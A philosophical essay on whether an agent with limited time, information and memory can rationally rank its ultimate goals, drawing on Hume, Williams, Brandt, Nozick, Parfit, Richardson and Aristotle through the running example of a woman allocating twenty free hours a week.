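# Can a Bounded Agent Rationally Rank Its Own Goals?

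## What it means for a limited agent to rank its goals

People have to decide what to aim at as well as how to get it. Someone choosing between training as a nurse and opening a shop usually wants a reason for putting one ahead of the other. Philosophers study such choices as part of practical reason, or reasoning about action, and have long disputed whether people can reason about their ultimate goals or only about how to achieve them. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study a related subject, bounded rationality, which concerns how a decision-maker with little time, incomplete information and limited ability to calculate chooses, or ought to choose. The two fields rarely draw on each other. Most theories of choice assume that the decision-maker already has preferences, while philosophers writing on ultimate goals seldom ask how long the thinking would take.

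An agent is anything that pursues goals. A limited agent has a set of candidate goals, a picture of the world, and a limited capacity to think and act, and it wants to rank the goals. Can it find an order that it has reason to accept?

"Reason to accept" can refer either to how well an agent's attitudes cohere or to what the agent has reason to do, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) draws. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and plans to mix it with tonic. Her plan fits her beliefs and wants, but if reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to carry it out. It seems unfair to fault a limited agent for facts it had no means of learning. We can still require that its ranking of goals fit its evidence and other attitudes and, more controversially, that the ranking put worthwhile things first.

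### Twenty hours a week

Suppose Marta has 20 free hours a week and five candidate goals. She could write a novel (10 hours a week), learn the cello (7), learn Portuguese (6), coach a children's football team (5) or take up running (4). There are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of these goals, from none to all five, and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rank the five without ties. With ten candidate goals, there are 1,024 sets and 3,628,800 rankings. Reading all those rankings at one per second, without a break, would take her six weeks.

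The number of possible orderings is a poor guide to the work of finding one, because Marta doesn't need to go through them all. If she could say which of any two goals comes first, and her answers never formed a cycle, she could sort five goals with at most seven comparisons and ten goals with at most 22.

The sets are more troublesome, because the goals compete for the same hours. Any two of Marta's five goals fit into her week; even the novel and the cello take only 17 hours. Yet four of the ten possible trios do not fit, and no four goals do, so comparing goals two at a time would never reveal the conflict. Nor can she choose a set from a ranking of single goals. If she ranks the novel first and the cello second and works down the list, she has three hours left, too few for any other goal. If she dropped the cello, she could fit in Portuguese and running, which would fill the week exactly.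 Whether that week is better depends on how the cello compares with Portuguese and running together, which her list does not show. To be thorough, she would have to consider whole sets, and each new candidate goal doubles their number. At five minutes a set, ten goals would take her more than 85 hours, over four weeks of the free time she was trying to allocate.

### Ends, desires, preferences and utilities

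David Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, defines ends as the things we do pursue, as opposed to the things we ought to pursue. This leaves open whether an agent has chosen a good end, which would be odd to ask if "end" already meant something worth choosing. A candidate end is something the agent could come to pursue. "Goal" means the same as "end" here. A goal may be an action, such as lighting a room, or a state of affairs, such as the room being lit.

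Schmidtz sorts ends by how they relate to one another. In his example, he wakes up wanting to run two miles. If he wants to run for its own sake, the run is a final end. If he wants to run to be healthy, it is an instrumental end, a means to something further. If he wants aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because running two miles is itself getting exercise. An end can belong to more than one category, since a person can run both for its own sake and for health. Marta may therefore have several reasons for one entry on her list, and a ranking that tests running only as a means to health would miss part of why it matters to her.

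Desires are less constrained than ends. A person can want global warming to stop immediately while believing this impossible, but cannot intend it. The example is R. Jay Wallace's, and Brunero discusses it in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*. Malle and Knobe (2001) likewise treat desire and intention as distinct states of mind that share a favourable attitude towards their object. The distinction holds even if intention is not a basic state of mind. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, and on that view a desire alone is still not an intention.

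Having a goal seems to fall between the two. Suppose a man believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do. He still gives himself a very small chance of making it by bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he can reasonably have the goal of arriving on time without intending to. Similarly, Marta can have the goal of finishing a novel before she is in a position to intend to finish one.

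The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's own evaluation of one item relative to another, whereas to desire something, or to call it good, is to evaluate a single item. A ranking of goals is a set of preferences among them, and merely having the goals does not give an agent that ranking. Tenenbaum (2023) uses himself as an example in *Precis of rational powers in action*. He has the ends of reading novels and of fulfilling his professional duties, but he thinks these ends don't determine whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly more work, because neither end fully specifies what would count as an acceptable way of achieving it.

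The last term, utility, is likely to mislead readers from outside the field. Early economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, so that a person preferred whatever gave more of it. If anyone could have measured that quantity, it would have provided an independent standard for ranking goals, though critics could object that pleasure is not all that matters. No one could measure it accurately, and in the twentieth century economists reversed the approach. They now start with preferences and construct utility to represent them.

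The construction works on prospects, which are lists of possible consequences with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out one standard version, which has three conditions:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it likes P at least as well as Q, and Q at least as well as R, then it likes P at least as well as R (transitivity).
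- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R in the agent's preferences, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to the agent as Q.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same third prospect, at the same odds, does not reverse their order.

If an agent's preferences meet all three, there is a function u that gives each consequence x a number, such that the agent prefers prospects with a higher value of V(P) = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. These utilities are derived from the agent's comparisons between prospects. Marta therefore cannot find out whether to prefer the novel to the cello by looking up which has the higher utility, because neither has a utility until she has made such comparisons.

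### Where the limits lie

In the classical theory of choice, the decision-maker attaches a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, puts all the pay-offs in one complete order, and knows either what will follow from each option or how probable each result is. The theory assumes that all this takes no effort. Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the usual starting point for the alternative, he proposed replacing this "global rationality" with rational behaviour suited to the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have in the environments where they live.

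Every physical agent, human or not, has fixed limits on its cognitive capacities and on the time available to it, a condition that Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, calls the finitary predicament. Even a creature that could use the resources of an entire galaxy until the heat death of the universe would be in this predicament, because a single belief has infinitely many logical consequences and no finite creature can draw them all. For the purposes of ranking goals, a bounded agent is one whose limits are also tight enough to affect what it can decide.

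Some of these limits concern information. Marta does not know whether she has the ear for the cello or whether anyone would publish her novel, and she may not know how much she would enjoy either. Simon's example is that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. He also distinguished the options open to an agent from the usually smaller set it considers, which in Marta's case is the five goals that occurred to her.

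An agent's computation is limited even when its information is complete. A chess player can see the whole board, but Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a similar example from Cherniak about beliefs. Checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would mean going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The article mistakenly describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of possible combinations of true and false among the 140 beliefs. Marta's goals have the same structure, so checking all their combinations takes far more computation than checking them in pairs.

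Memory limits people's ability to rank their goals more than they tend to notice. In 1956 George Miller put the capacity of human short-term memory at about seven items, and later work suggests that it may be as low as four (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A person with ten goals will compare a few at a time, and may forget the reasons for early placements before finishing the list. Cherniak (1983) argues that the structure of human memory bears directly on basic philosophical questions about rationality, though philosophers have tended to ignore facts about memory as matters for psychology or teaching.

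Time differs from the other limits because thinking and acting both use it. If Marta spends an hour comparing the cello with Portuguese, she can't spend that hour practising either. Most remedies for the other limits also take time, as when she has trial lessons to gather information or writes things down to make up for a poor memory.

An agent's ability to carry out a goal may also affect how it should rank that goal. Simon observed that what theorists call the agent's environment may lie partly "within the skin", as when an animal's top speed restricts what it can choose to do. Character can restrict choice in a similar way. In a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book but is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts the commission. It is unclear whether he ought to accept, and equally unclear how high Marta should rank a novel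 she would probably abandon in March.

### A standard, a cost and an order

A bounded agent faces three difficulties in ranking its goals. The first, which even an agent without limits would face, is finding a standard for judging final ends. Lesser ends are easier to judge. Schmidtz explains that we criticise an instrumental end by asking whether pursuing it really helps to secure the further end, and a constitutive end by asking whether pursuing it really is a way of pursuing the further end. When two constitutive ends both pass, smaller considerations can decide. If Schmidtz wants exercise, he can ask whether a stationary bicycle would be easier on his knees than a run, take less time, or disturb the neighbours, and if none of this separates them he can pick either. All these tests depend on a further end, and if Marta wants to write the novel for its own sake, she has no further end to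 test it against. Instrumentalists, who hold that reason judges only means, conclude that reasoning can take her no further. Formal models of choice tend to assume the same. Simon, for example, lists the ordering of pay-offs among the givens that are "not themselves the objects of rational calculation". Schmidtz thinks that a final end can be justified, though its justification differs in kind from those of the ends below it.

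Ranking goals also takes effort. The statistician Leonard Savage saw this problem in the theory of probability he had helped to build. To comply fully with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could take the effort of thinking into account. He suspected that any attempt would end in paradox, but could not prove it. The problem is worse for goals, because a bettor at least knows what the prize is worth. Marta would have to weigh an hour of further thought against the value of a better ranking, which depends on comparisons she has not yet made. Simon granted that an agent could work out how long to keep searching if it knew what resources the search would use and could measure them on the same scale as the pay-offs. But he argued that organisms do not in general know this.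 Working it out would take thought, and thinking about that would take more. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, counts this regress among the best-known paradoxes of the subject.

There may also be no complete order to find. Simon pointed out that someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no common measure for these factors and no set of weights for combining them. In *Rational Powers in Action IV*, a post on The Brains Blog, Tenenbaum says that much of the choice among competing ends involves this kind of incomparability, where he thinks the tools of decision theory fail. A partial order is sometimes enough. Someone who has to choose one of five objects and knows she prefers A to the rest doesn't need to rank the other four. Marta has room for two or three goals, so she needs a somewhat fuller order, but she can leave the goals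 at the bottom of her list unranked.

When a gap in an agent's ranking matters, whether more thought would help depends on the type of gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three. Marta may already have a preference between the cello and Portuguese, which more thought would uncover. Her preference may be undetermined, so that she could fill the gap either way, and more thought might help her form one. Or the gap may be irresolvable, as it perhaps is for someone asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, and more thought would be wasted. An agent with unlimited time could keep thinking until it knew which type of gap it had. If Marta has compared the cello with Portuguese for an hour and has no answer, she has to decide whether to spend another hour without knowing whether more thought could produce one.

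## Whether reason can criticise a final goal

Instrumentalists hold that reason cannot tell Marta whether to want to write a novel for its own sake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A reason for having a goal must come from a further goal that it serves.
2. Chains of goals stop. An agent that wants A for the sake of B, and B for the sake of C, must sooner or later reach something it wants for its own sake.
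3. The last goal in a chain serves no further goal.
4. So no agent has a reason for the last goal in a chain, and reason can neither recommend that goal nor condemn it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. He might instead say that he needs health to work, work to earn money, and money for pleasure, but he could not give a reason for wanting pleasure. Hume thought every such chain of reasons must end, since it cannot go back for ever and "something must be desirable on its own account".

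Hume had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false or contradict reason. His being angry no more refers to something else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. The second case applies to rankings as well as goals. If Marta agreed that the novel would do her more good and still put running first, Hume would find no fault in her reasoning.

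Hume's best-known remark on the subject is that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He still thought that reason could change what people want, since someone who learns that a fruit tastes bad stops wanting it, although Millican (2023), in *Hume*, observes that readers commonly take the remark to mean that reason is wholly impotent. Hume also explained why people think they reason about their ultimate ends. Some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that they feel like judgements. On this account, when Marta thinks the matter over on a quiet evening and decides that the novel matters most, a calm desire has outweighed a less calm one.

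Two centuries later Russell (1954), in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, quoted Hume's sentence and fully endorsed it. He took reason to be the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve. A traveller bound for New York can use reason to rule out the plane to Constantinople, but not to decide whether he should go to New York. Russell would not call even the Count of Monte Cristo's aims irrational, though the Count devotes years to revenge. He considered an aim irrational only if it was impossible to achieve.

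### Where the argument is open to attack

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Schmidtz rejects that premise because he thinks an agent can have a reason to acquire a final end without pursuing that end for the sake of anything else. The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because they concern only reasons for having a goal. Even if there are no such reasons, there may be reasons against the goal, such as a conflict with the agent's other goals. Instrumentalists can accept that such reasons exist, and many do.

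Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, set out a more awkward objection to instrumentalism. Many people are drawn to the view because they doubt that a scientific picture of the world has room for objective standards. But the requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends looks like an objective standard, since it applies to agents whether or not they want to comply. Anyone who rejects all objective standards should apparently reject this one too, and would then have no theory of practical reason.

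It is also unclear what the requirement gives an agent reason to do. Suppose Marta takes up the cello on a whim. If having the goal gives her a reason to spend £600 on an instrument, she can create reasons just by adopting goals, which most philosophers find implausible. If it does not, something else must determine whether the goal gives her reasons. One solution is to read the requirement as a choice between taking the means and giving up the goal. Marta can then comply by dropping the cello, so adopting the goal does not by itself give her a reason to spend £600. But the requirement does not answer her question of which goals to drop.

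### Utilities taken as given

Standard decision theory adopts the instrumentalist view, because its conditions concern only how an agent's preferences relate to one another. The theory does not address whether Marta should have preferred the novel to the cello.

Expected utility theory counts two agents with opposite preferences as equally rational. Let u be Marta's utility function, and suppose a second agent assigns −u(x) to every consequence x. She values a prospect P at Σ pᵢ·(−u(xᵢ)) = −V(P), where V(P) is its value to Marta, so she reverses all of Marta's rankings. If Marta most wants to finish her novel and least wants to lose both hands, the second agent most wants to lose both hands. She can still compare any two prospects, her preferences form no cycles, and she satisfies continuity and independence whenever Marta does.

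The theory allows some criticism of final goals. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe how followers of Hume widened the instrumentalist view from single ends to an agent's ends taken together. A person's desire for leisure may have to give way because satisfying it would frustrate the professional success she wants more. She then has a reason to demote a goal that depends only on her own goals. This kind of criticism is possible only if people can fail to do what best serves their preferences. If economists infer a person's preferences from whatever she does, almost any behaviour counts as maximising utility, and nobody can be at fault. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* states that, on this whole approach, a maximiser cannot rationally justify the final ends she happens to have, or revise them in the light of a different conception of the good.

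### Mistakes that an instrumentalist can find

Suppose Marta wants to be a novelist for its own sake, and believes that novelists spend their days talking to other writers, when most spend them alone. Her goal is final, but it depends on this false belief, and she may lose the goal when she learns the truth. Hume insisted that in such cases only the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. This distinction makes little practical difference, since correcting the judgement removes the passion. Many maximisers therefore count only the desires that an agent would keep if she were well informed, calm and paying attention. Wallace and Kiesewetter call this laundering, and point out that one could also remove desires that are objectionable in themselves. Doing so would abandon Hume's framework, because it requires a standard that does not come from the agent.

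Conflict between goals is easier to spot. Russell's example is wanting to get drunk tonight and to be mentally at one's best tomorrow morning. He borrowed Leibniz's word "compossible" for desires that an agent can satisfy together. Marta's three goals, the novel, the cello and Portuguese, are not compossible in an ordinary week, because they would take 23 hours and she has 20. Which one should give way depends on what she cares about more, and for an instrumentalist that is a fact about her that reasoning can only identify.

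People also misdescribe what they want. Russell imagines an old-fashioned schoolmaster who enjoys caning boys and persuades himself that it reforms them. When a psychiatrist tells him that caning does not reform some of them, he flies into a rage. If he had wanted only to reform the boys, he would have had reason to be grateful for the information. Marta could test her own goal in a similar way by asking whether she would still want the ten hours a week if a finished novel with her name on it appeared on her desk tomorrow. If not, she wanted to have written a novel, and the writing was a means that she had listed as a final end.

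Having a goal may even make it harder to achieve, because of how other people respond to it. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) discusses situations in which an agent's preferences affect what others choose. A trader known to care only about money may find that nobody will deal with him on trust, and would make more money if he also cared about keeping his word.

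These checks suit an agent with little time. Marta can run each of them on a single goal in an evening, and any mistake she finds is real even if she has missed others. She learns much less if she finds nothing wrong.

### Imagination as part of deliberation

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams kept Hume's idea that reasons depend on what already moves the agent, but took a broader view of deliberation. He called the agent's existing motivations S, which includes loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires. Williams later preferred to say that an agent has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from S.

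Finding a means is only one kind of step along such a route. Marta could realise that Portuguese and the cello stop competing if she learns one this year and the other next year. If two goals do conflict, she could ask which matters more to her. She could also make a vague goal more definite, as people do when they want an entertaining evening and decide what would count as one.

Williams included imagination in deliberation because an agent can have all its facts right and still not picture what it wants in enough detail. A man may think he has reason to bring something about, then imagine it more concretely and find that he no longer wants it. He may also form new desires by imagining possibilities he had not thought of. The process still starts from S, since what he imagines attracts or repels him through dispositions he already has. Marta knows that beginners on the cello make an unpleasant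 noise, but imagining two winters of it in her spare room may change her mind without adding to her factual beliefs.

Williams accepted that the account has a limit. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, Owen has no reason to enlist if no deliberation from his own motivations could bring him to do so. Williams argued that a reason must be capable of explaining someone's action, and that only the agent's motivations can explain a deliberate action. Owen's family would have to claim that he would come to want to enlist if he deliberated correctly. But they deny that this new motivation need come from any he already has, so he has nothing to deliberate from.

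Opponents reply that beliefs change in response to evidence without any earlier desire to believe, and ask why motivations could not respond to reasons in the same way. Wallace and Kiesewetter report this reply and leave the dispute open. The dispute matters a great deal to the general theory of reasons but less to Marta, who cares about all five of her goals.

Under Williams's test, a limited agent can more easily show that she has a reason than that she has none. Marta needs to find only one sound route to learning the cello to show that she has a reason to learn it, but to show that she has none, she would have to rule out every route, including those that run through things she has not yet imagined. Williams himself remarked that we are likely to know only seldom that someone could not reach a motive by deliberating. The search also has no point of completion. *The Indeterminacy of Desire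 and Practical Reason* explains that this is because deliberation, on Williams's view, follows imagination rather than rules, which leaves it partly indeterminate what an agent has reason to do. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether the notion of a sound route might defeat Williams's view on its own terms, even if external reasons do not exist. Marta can accept the indeterminacy, provided she treats "I can find no reason for this goal" as a report on her search so far.

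### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt tried to turn this kind of reflection into a test. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that an agent should repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without praise, threats or persuasion from anyone. A desire is rational if it would survive or arise from this process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if the process would extinguish it. Brandt wanted the test to identify desires and aversions that people have absorbed from their parents or culture without much experience of the thing itself. A woman whose family looked down on manual work may hold no false belief about carpentry and still be unable to consider it. If her aversion faded after she had thought often and clearly about what carpenters do, Brandt would call it irrational.

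This goes beyond correcting false beliefs and applies directly to final goals. Murphy (1999) describes a related family of theories of well-being, on which a person's good is what she would desire in a hypothetical situation ideal for desiring. Defenders of these theories disagree about the details of that situation, but Murphy reports that they all seem to think an adequate theory needs a strong information condition.

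Philosophers dispute whether surviving the process makes a desire rational. Allan Gibbard and others have objected that vivid thought can weaken good motives as well as bad ones. An honest official who thought every day about what a bribe would buy might end up taking it, but that would hardly show that his honesty had been irrational. David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can be represented in many ways. A film about an orchestra and a table of its players' wages may both be accurate but influence Marta in opposite ways. Unless Brandt can say which representation counts, the test may have no single result.

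Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, makes vivid representation part of the definition of desire. On his view, something matters to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her. The condition has to be hypothetical, because nobody can think of everything she cares about at once. A loving father mending a tap to help pay his children's college fees is not thinking about his children, but they are still dear to him. Fehige adds qualifications for drugs, bad moods and habit, and suggests asking how the person would respond in a cool hour. This definition changes what an instrumentalist can say about goals. If a goal would leave Marta indifferent when she pictured it properly, the instrumentalist can say, without criticising any end, that it was never an end of hers in the relevant sense.

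No bounded agent can run Brandt's test as he stated it. He limited the information to what is available from the science and public evidence of the agent's day, but that is still far more than anyone has. Even a small part of it takes time to consider. If 200 facts bear on whether Marta should learn the cello, and she thinks about each for ten minutes on three occasions, she will need 100 hours, or five weeks of her free time, to assess this one goal.

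She could settle for a partial test, but it may mislead her. Thinking about the noise may end her desire for the cello, and then learning that adult beginners play together on Thursdays may bring it back. What she wants partway through may therefore differ from what she would want after considering all the facts. The most she can do is start with the facts she thinks are most likely to change her ranking, and treat the result as tentative. That seems worth doing, though it tests her goals against only the facts she chose, which is less than Brandt asked for.

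### Conditions on a set of preferences

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick looked for conditions on the rationality of goals beyond their effective pursuit, and arrived at 23 constraints on preferences. Some repeat the standard conditions of decision theory and add that the agent should, other things being equal, prefer to satisfy them. Others concern the agent's preferences about its own preferences and about the processes that produced them. A further group covers what anyone needs in order to have preferences and act on them, such as staying alive. A person who, for no reason, prefers to be dead violates one of these.

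Nozick's constraints distinguish Marta from her mirror image. If Marta wants to stay alive and able to choose, her double wants the opposite, and so violates the constraints even though she meets the requirements of decision theory. It is harder to show that Hume's man, who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, violates them. The destruction of the world would end his capacity to prefer anything, but Nozick requires him to value that capacity only when other things are equal, and he cares a great deal about his finger. The constraints also don't help Marta rank the novel and the cello, since a person can pursue either while alive and in her right mind.

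Marta would need at most 45 comparisons to check that her preferences among ten single goals contain no cycles, but more than 520,000 to check her preferences among the 1,024 possible sets of those goals. At a minute each, the larger check would take about a year without sleep, so in practice she could not confirm that she meets the standard conditions for the choices that matter to her.

One of Nozick's constraints takes much less effort to apply. If Marta prefers the cello to Portuguese, she should be willing to switch that preference for a small gain, unless she has a reason for preferring the cello or for wanting to keep the preference. Suppose a neighbour offers her free Portuguese lessons. If she has neither kind of reason, she should be ready to let the offer change her ranking. If she refuses, she probably has a reason that she had not put into words, and she can now look for it.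 The constraint does not define a good reason, but a person with an hour to spare can use it to sort her preferences, one at a time, into those she should be ready to trade and those she should examine further.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the most discussed attempt to describe a preference that is irrational in itself. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the pain will be just as bad, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought it plain that this man's preferences are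 irrational, because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to care about it less. If he was right, reason can criticise a final goal, contrary to Hume's view.

An instrumentalist can find some fault with the man. Suppose he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to move it to Tuesday, when it will hurt far more. On Tuesday morning he minds the pain he is about to feel, so he pays another £10 to move it back. He has lost £20 and kept his original appointment. But he could avoid this loss by making the booking he chose on Monday impossible to change. He would then suffer the agony on Tuesday, so the lost money is not what is wrong with him.

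One could instead require agents to count their future preferences along with their present ones. The man knows on Monday what he will want on Tuesday, so under that rule he has to give it weight. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that this position is hard to maintain, because someone who must consider desires he does not yet have may wonder why he can ignore other people's desires.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. She holds that what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from its own evaluative attitudes, so if the man's attitudes are coherent, he has no reason to care about his future Tuesdays. She thinks we find this hard to accept because we picture an otherwise ordinary person, who would have many other attitudes that count against his indifference. When we work out in detail what a fully coherent man of this kind would be like,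 he is so unlike us that we should trust our first reaction less.

The central question is whether a future pain gives the person who will feel it a reason to avoid it, whatever he cares about now. Parfit thought it obviously does. Street can explain why it seems to, but she has to accept that for some possible agents it does not. People who share Parfit's conviction will count that as a refutation of her view, and further argument seems unlikely to move either side.

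A limited agent can use Parfit's example without settling the dispute. It can look for places where its preferences treat two things differently and ask how those things differ. This is quick for any distinction the agent has noticed, but it can't list the ones it has missed. Suppose Marta realises that, in putting the novel first, she gave no weight to any tedious hour that falls after Christmas. Street's defence would cover her only if this indifference fitted everything else she cares about. Marta can't check everything, but she doesn't need to, because she already cares how her winters go and knows that she will mind the tedium in January. She therefore has reason to go back and count those hours.

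## Making goals definite and fitting them together

Aristotle appears to have thought, some two thousand years before Hume, that we do not deliberate about ends. He wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and works out how to achieve it. If the same is true of Marta, she can deliberate about how to write her novel but not about whether to have that goal.

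Many modern scholars think Aristotle was less restrictive than this. The Greek phrase that translators often translate as "means" is closer to "things towards the end". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, pointed out that it covers things that cause an end, as wearing a cloak causes warmth, and things that are part or all of an end, as a good dinner may be part of an enjoyable evening. He thought people deliberate mostly about what would make up an end, because they start with vague wants such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday, and can't look for means until they decide what would count as one. Aurel Kolnai had already defended a similar view in "Deliberation is of Ends" (1961–2). He described people as having many goals at once, some in harmony and some in conflict, and thought that treating deliberation as a search for means gave a meagre picture of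 it.

Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, takes literally Aristotle's claim that we do not deliberate about ends. Aristotle held that we deliberate only about what is in our power. Nobody can simply choose to be healthy, though anyone can choose to take a walk for the sake of health. The same goes for flourishing, which Aristotle took to be the end of human life by nature. On Cammack's reading, people can still reason about ends without deliberating about them. When Aristotle himself reasons about what flourishing is, he uses verbs for searching, defining and examining, and never the verb for deliberating.

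She also rejects Wiggins's examples. She argues that a trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are three means to an amusing evening, and that nobody needs a private definition of "amusing evening" to choose between them. Someone who tries to define it is, in her view, doing philosophy rather than deciding what to do. This seems too quick, because a trip to the pub that goes well is itself the amusing evening, not a cause of it. Cammack can call the trip a means only in the broad sense that Wiggins pointed out, and choosing between means in that sense is most of what he had in mind.

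The dispute makes little difference to whether Marta can deliberate about her goals. Cammack reads Aristotle as reserving "the end of an agent" for flourishing and its parts, such as friendship, honour and knowledge. Learning the cello only contributes to these, so Marta may deliberate about it, and about her other four goals. Cammack adds that Aristotle had no objection to putting one part of flourishing ahead of another in a particular situation. On this view, Marta can't deliberate about whether to make flourishing her end. Cammack thinks practical reason needs that limit, because if agents chose everything they aimed at, the final answer to "why?" would always be that they wanted to.

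### From a vague goal to a definite one

During the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a system of programmable metro seats that would carry each passenger to a destination without stops or changes. Millgram (2008) uses the project in *Specificationism* to show how indefinite a goal can be. Anyone stuck in traffic might agree that someone should build Aramis, but no supplier could bid to make a part until engineers had decided what it was. Philosophers use the term "specification" for the thinking that makes a goal definite in this way.

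Richardson (1994) gives a book-length account of specification in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. A specification adds detail to an end, such as when, how or for whom, so that whatever meets the narrower version also meets the broader one. Richardson defines this relation in the chapter *Specifying ends*, where he distinguishes it from finding a means and from deducing what to do from a rule. He can do so because he does not treat ends as exceptionless rules about every possible act.

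Suppose Ruth is a biologist with two young children. She wants to be a good parent and to do serious research, each for its own sake. Both goals are vague, and she has assumed without much thought that a good parent is at home whenever the children are and that a serious researcher runs a large laboratory. The laboratory would take 50 hours a week, but she has only 30 while the children are at school. She could look for means to achieve both goals as she understands them, which would require finding another 20 hours. She could rank the goals, putting one first and letting the other give way whenever they clashed. Or she could ask whether either goal has to mean what she assumed.

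She tries out more definite versions of her goals. If being a good parent meant paying for the best education, she could send the children to boarding school and the conflict would disappear, but this version clashes with her wish to know her children. If serious research meant keeping up with the journals, an afternoon a week would do, but she wouldn't call that serious research. It would work better to collect the children from school and eat with them most evenings, and to try to answer one substantial research question every few years, using data she can analyse during school hours.

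In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson argued that an agent should choose the version of an end that gives the best fit among all the agent's ends. Ruth's ends include earning enough and staying married, so a version that settled the original conflict could still fail by creating another. As a limited agent, Ruth could not apply this test if she first had to list everything she cares about. Richardson's answer, which draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, is that a trained perception of the situation helps make her aware of the ends that bear on it. When she pictures the boarding school, she sees what is wrong with it without consulting a list. She may also overlook something, and then her judgement of fit will be wrong.

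Ruth no longer needs an overall ranking of parenthood and research. She knows that dinner with the children comes before an extra experiment, and that an hour of analysis at eleven in the morning takes nothing from them. Marta can likewise specify the three goals that overran her week by three hours. If "learn the cello" means playing with the Thursday beginners, and that takes four hours a week, including practice, instead of seven, the novel, the cello and Portuguese fit exactly into her 20 hours. Some pairs of goals may conflict under every specification the agent could accept, but she can't tell that from the vague versions.

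The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have objected that a rational choice between ends needs a common measure of their value. Richardson replies, in a passage Eugene Garver quotes in a review of the book, that Sidgwick wrongly expected the most general principles to be the most authoritative. Ruth may be surer that she should be at her daughter's bedside after an operation than of any principle about families and careers. She can reject a specification that conflicts with that judgement, even without a scale for weighing research against children. Richardson also holds that the deliberator decides when deliberation ends, and that no ultimate principle fixes a stopping place. This suits an agent with little time, but it gives Ruth no guidance on when to stop.

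### What experience adds

Specification starts from ends that an agent already has, and takes them more or less on trust. Millgram thinks people can also find out from experience what is worth pursuing, a process he calls practical induction. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview about this work, he explains that people learn what matters by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised, and generalise from those experiences. He went into philosophy to establish lasting results. He found that other philosophers took such results apart, but that he found it very rewarding both to try to solve problems and to dismantle other people's solutions, and this experience changed his view of what was worth doing.

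An agent can learn this way without first achieving the whole goal. Millgram suggests picking out the parts of a large goal that might disappoint and experimenting with those first. Much of writing a novel is sitting alone and rewriting, so Marta could spend four Saturday mornings rewriting an old short story. At three hours a morning, this would take little more time than one week's work on the novel. If she hates it, she will have learned something she could not have learned by comparing the novel with the cello.

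Experience can also mislead Marta. The first month of the cello is probably the worst, so a short trial would make it seem less enjoyable than it would become, while a short trial of Portuguese might include only the pleasant part. She also has to decide whether a bad morning shows that she dislikes rewriting, dislikes that story, or slept badly.

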